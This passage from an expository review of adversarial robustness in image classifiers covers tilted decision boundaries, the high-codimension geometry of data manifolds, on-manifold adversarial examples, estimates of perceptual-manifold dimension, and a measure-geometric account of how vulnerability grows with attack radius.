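Tanay and Griffin showed how a boundary can run close to every image and still separate the classes. Suppose an image has just two values, x and z. One class has x = −1, the other has x = 1, and in both classes z varies around 0 with a standard deviation of only 0.001. The boundary x = 0 gives a typical image a margin of 1. If we tilt this boundary by 89 degrees, the margin falls to cos 89°, or about 0.017. The tilted boundary misclassifies an image only if its z value is at least about 0.017 from zero, which is 17 standard deviations. Accuracy on new images is therefore still essentially perfect, but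 an attacker can change the predicted class of a typical image by moving z by about 0.017.

Tanay and Griffin analysed a less favourable case, in which the images form a single cloud centred on the boundary, with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of the images, but reduces the typical distance from an image to the boundary to about a sixth of its original value. If the images do not vary in the second direction, no tilt below 90 degrees changes any label.

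To see when training produces such a tilt, they returned to their artificial images with a black or white right half and replaced 5% of them with pure noise, which no classifier can label better than by guessing. A support vector machine allowed to misclassify some training images stayed within 3 degrees of the direction joining the two class averages, while one that had to separate every training image tilted by 87 degrees. If the tilted boundary still passed midway between the averages, each average would be only about a twentieth as far from it as from an untilted boundary.

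The second machine maximised the smallest margin in the training set, as a support vector machine should. But it did so by using faint patterns that happened to separate the noise images, which made the typical margin tiny. A few bad images can therefore cause large-margin training to produce small margins for most images. MMA training is less prone to this because it averages the margins.

The same thing happened with real digits. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the penalty on large weights in a linear classifier for 3s and 7s, its tilt grew from 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest at an intermediate tilt. When the penalty was weakest, the classifier fitted the training digits almost perfectly but relied on directions of low variance and did worse on new digits. The penalty also has to apply to the weights on the original pixel values. When they first rescaled the data to have equal variance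 in every direction, the classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but changes of the order of 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to make it misclassify images.

Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks have a curved version of this tilt, caused by overfitting. Prach and Lampert's experiment supports only part of that idea, because an ordinary network classified new photographs well from low-variance components alone. Training a network without the tilt may therefore make it somewhat less accurate.

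*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training stops decision boundaries from running close to the data in directions along which images do not vary. The conjecture draws on the observation that training against stronger attacks brings a network's adversarial examples closer to the image manifold.

### How many balls it takes to cover a neighbourhood

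In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) modelled each class as a k-dimensional surface in d-dimensional pixel space. The codimension, d − k, is the number of directions that lead off the surface. A robust classifier has to be right at every point within ε of the surface, but adversarial training checks only balls around the training images.

Take a flat two-dimensional sheet in 3,072 dimensions, and balls of radius 1 centred on points of the sheet. A square grid with one ball for every two units of area is enough to cover the sheet itself. Covering the tube of radius 1 around it takes at least

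d / (2π) = 3,072 / 6.28 ≈ 489

balls per unit of area, about a thousand times as many.

The difference arises because nearly all of a high-dimensional tube's volume lies near its outer edge, with half of it more than 0.9997 from the sheet. At a distance h from the sheet, a ball of radius 1 covers a disc of radius √(1 − h²), which is about 0.02 when h is 0.9997. For a 28-dimensional surface, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula gives more than 10³⁷ balls per unit of volume.

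These numbers assume that the balls and the tube have the same radius. If the tube's radius is only 0.5, each ball of radius 1 covers every point of the tube that lies above a disc of radius 0.87, whatever the codimension, so two balls for every three units of area are enough. Training at a larger radius than the one required should therefore help in principle, although it reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10.

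The theorem also allows the classifier to behave arbitrarily outside the balls, but real networks don't, or they would certify almost no new photographs. If a 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius R at a training image, the proof guarantees a radius of at least R − s at a new image a distance s away. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 would need about 10³¹ images before s was typically as small as 1. At current radii, the guarantee therefore covers almost no new photographs, and the network can certify the rest only by generalising.

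*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) argues that an attacker confined to balls around the training images cannot reach most of the tube, so adversarial training never corrects the errors there.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image, handles this geometry better. Moving a point straight off a flat sheet adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point on that sheet, so the same training point stays closest. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this on two parallel sheets a distance 2 apart. With 450 training points, the nearest-neighbour classifier resisted every attack they tried. Adversarially trained networks were less robust even with 6,498 points, and became easier to fool as the codimension grew.

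On MNIST, the nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.5 that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%. But an attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled it, sometimes by producing digits that began to look like the other class.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also counted how often adversarial changes for two concentric circles pointed within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle. The last column below gives the share of random directions that would pass the same test.

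| Codimension | Adversarial changes within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | Over 99.9% |

In low codimension, the attacks clearly tended to leave the circle. The test is uninformative in high codimension because almost every direction leads off the circle.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for errors on the manifold itself, where images are realistic. They created a dataset called FONTS by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. Because they knew how each image had been made, they knew the manifold exactly. For handwritten characters, pictures of clothes and photographs of faces, they approximated the manifold by training a separate image generator for each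 class.

Ordinary attacks moved images off the manifold almost at right angles to it. On FONTS, the closest legitimate letter to an attacked image was nearly always the original. As with the circles, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the images have 784 pixel values and each letter can vary in only a few ways, so a random change would move an image off the manifold at nearly the same angle.

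Stutz and colleagues attacked on the manifold by changing the generator's inputs instead of the pixels. They found realistic images that the networks misclassified, such as an 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar. These were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually needed larger pixel changes. For the face photographs, most of the images this attack produced were unrealistic because the generator was poor.

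Stutz and colleagues trained networks on 250 to 40,000 images. As more images lowered test error, attacks on the manifold succeeded less often, which suggests that these adversarial examples are classification errors found by deliberate search. Ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before, except against adversarially trained networks. More images alone may therefore do little to widen a normally trained network's margins. On FONTS, adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of normal training.

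The concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues are another example of fragility without high codimension. Each sphere is a 499-dimensional surface in 500-dimensional space, so only one direction is perpendicular to it at any point, yet attacks found errors on the sphere itself, close to most of its points.

### Measuring a network's perceptual manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared the dimension of the data with that of pixel space. Salvatore and colleagues instead measured a network's perceptual manifold for a class, which they defined as all the pictures that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence.

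They sampled this set by starting from an image of uniform random noise. At each step, the program changed the pixels in the direction that most increased the network's confidence in the chosen class, and reset any value that left the range from 0 to 1. It stopped when confidence passed 90%. They estimated the set's dimension in two ways, using up to a million samples per class.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal components:

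participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If ten directions have equal variance, the ratio is 10. If one of them has nine times the variance of each of the others, the ratio falls to 3.6. Directions in which the samples vary only slightly therefore add little to the ratio.

The other method estimates dimension by dividing each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, half of these ratios should exceed 2^(1/d), which is 1.035 for 20 dimensions and 1.0014 for 500. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension, so large estimates are only lower bounds.

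| Pictures of one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | About 10 | About 20 |
| Perceptual manifold, standard network | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Perceptual manifold, CLIP ("a photo of a cat") | 2,650 | At least 412 |
| Perceptual manifold, most robust networks | About 250 | At least 150 |

CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, so Salvatore and colleagues used similarity to a caption instead of confidence. At full resolution, its participation ratio exceeded 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, even for a caption of random letters. The ratio for a standard ImageNet network exceeded 130,000, compared with about 20 for natural images of a class.

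Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have a lower dimension, although none had been trained to reduce it. In the most robust networks, the classes with the lowest dimensions produced some recognisable pictures. One network with 71% robust accuracy turned noise into a recognisable horse, dog and deer, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80 respectively. Samples from standard networks still looked like noise.

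Salvatore and colleagues concluded that a network's perceptual manifolds are so large that every image lies close to all of them. On this view, robustness requires reducing the manifolds' dimension to roughly that of natural images.

### The distance to a random ellipsoid

They supported this with the ellipsoid model from the previous section, in which a filled ellipsoid represents the perceptual manifold and extends in d of the D dimensions of pixel space. The ellipsoid's centre and the picture are independent random points in the cube of possible images. Each coordinate of each point has variance 1/12, so each coordinate of their difference has variance 1/6.

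In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, the picture can't get any closer, so these contribute (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance. Within the other d directions, the picture is typically √(d/6) from the centre. Salvatore and colleagues replaced the ellipsoid with a sphere whose radius R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The picture then lies √(d/6) − R outside the surface, or inside it if this number is negative:

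squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

When d is small, this gives about 3,072/6 = 512, the same as for two random pictures. For the full-dimensional case, Salvatore and colleagues drew the semi-axes at random between 6 and 30 and reported a squared distance of about 50. The mean square of such axes is 372, so R is 19.3. Since √(3,072/6) is 22.6, their formula instead gives (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11.

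The reported figure is more accurate than the formula's, since a calculation using the nearest point on the ellipsoid gives about 52. The formula's result is too low because the sphere extends 19.3 in every direction, while the ellipsoid is much thinner in some directions. Taking square roots gives distances of 7.2 and 3.3, so the model's conclusion holds with either one.

A larger weakness of the model is that an ellipsoid with these axes has more than 10²⁰⁰ times the volume of the cube that contains every possible image. Nearly all of the ellipsoid therefore lies outside the cube, where a real perceptual manifold cannot extend.

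### What the dimension measures

The set of pictures with more than 90% confidence has the full 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not, because confidence changes continuously and any small enough change to a picture in the set keeps its confidence above 90%. The estimates of 3,060 and 250 therefore describe how the samples spread out, which depends on where the sampling starts.

For a standard network, the samples probably get most of their dimension from the starting noise. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite, and the standard network's samples had a ratio of about 3,060. On ImageNet, the same calculation gives about 131,000, and the measured figure was just over 130,000. Salvatore and colleagues also found that the program had to change the noise less for less robust networks,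 and that the distance it moved the noise approached zero for the most fragile ones.

Low robust accuracy and high measured dimension may thus both result from a network's sensitivity to small changes. If a tiny change to a noise image makes a network confident, the changed image is still almost pure noise and has nearly the full dimension of noise. Making a robust network confident takes a larger change, which overwrites more of the noise and so lowers the measured dimension. The correlation across the 18 networks would then appear even if dimension had no effect on robustness.

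Salvatore and colleagues repeated the procedure from natural images and found that the distances were slightly shorter than those from noise but closely tracked them. Noise is therefore a reasonable substitute for natural images when measuring distance. It is not a reasonable substitute when measuring dimension, because for a fragile network, samples started from natural images would barely differ from those images, so their participation ratio would probably be close to 10.

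Some results also fit poorly with the claim that robustness requires a low dimension. One network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016 across classes. It had more than half of the best networks' robustness, yet some of its classes were almost as high-dimensional as a standard network's. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples varied matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance, so a lower dimension had not brought the perceptual manifolds much closer to the image manifold.

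Sampling was also less uniform for robust networks, which more often needed added noise or momentum. Sampling failed for one class in each of two networks, one of which is the network by Bartoldson and colleagues that leads RobustBench. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks whose gradients give little useful direction.

None of the 18 networks was certified, so the study does not show whether small certified radii are associated with high-dimensional perceptual manifolds. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the confidence threshold implies a certificate. A class with more than 90% confidence is more than nine times as probable as the runner-up, so the score gap is at least ln 9, or 2.2. Dividing by √2 gives a certified radius of at least 1.55 for every picture in the perceptual manifold. If the network multiplies its scores by τ before computing confidence, this lower bound becomes 1.55/τ, or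 0.016 for τ = 100. A comparison between certified networks would therefore have to account for τ.

### Vulnerable images and the attacks that reach them

A gradient-based search finds only the errors it reaches. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes how many images lie close to a boundary from whether a particular attack can get from those images to the boundary. In the ordinary case, Huang's "escape energy" is the input margin, and the "vulnerable mass" at radius δ is the share of images whose margin is at most δ.

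Huang proved how this share grows when the radius increases from δ to δ + t. Under regularity assumptions, each part of the image manifold adds an amount proportional to t^γ for small t, where

γ = (m − j) / β.

Here m is the dimension of the image manifold, and j is the number of directions along it in which the margin stays constant to first order. In the remaining directions, the margin grows in proportion to distance to the power β. In the simplest case, the margin changes steadily in one direction, so γ is 1 and doubling t doubles the number of newly vulnerable images. If the margin grows only quadratically in that direction, γ is one half, and even a small increase in radius makes many more images vulnerable.

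The exponent depends on the dimension of the image manifold but not on the number of pixels. Directions off the manifold still help determine the margin at which vulnerability begins, because the shortest route from a photograph to the boundary usually runs along them. Huang's theory takes that margin as given, so it describes how vulnerability spreads but doesn't explain why boundaries lie so close to photographs.

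The theory does not refute the perceptual-manifold account, but it suggests that the samples show only which images, among those the classifier labels confidently, gradient ascent reaches from noise. Another search could reach different parts of the same region.
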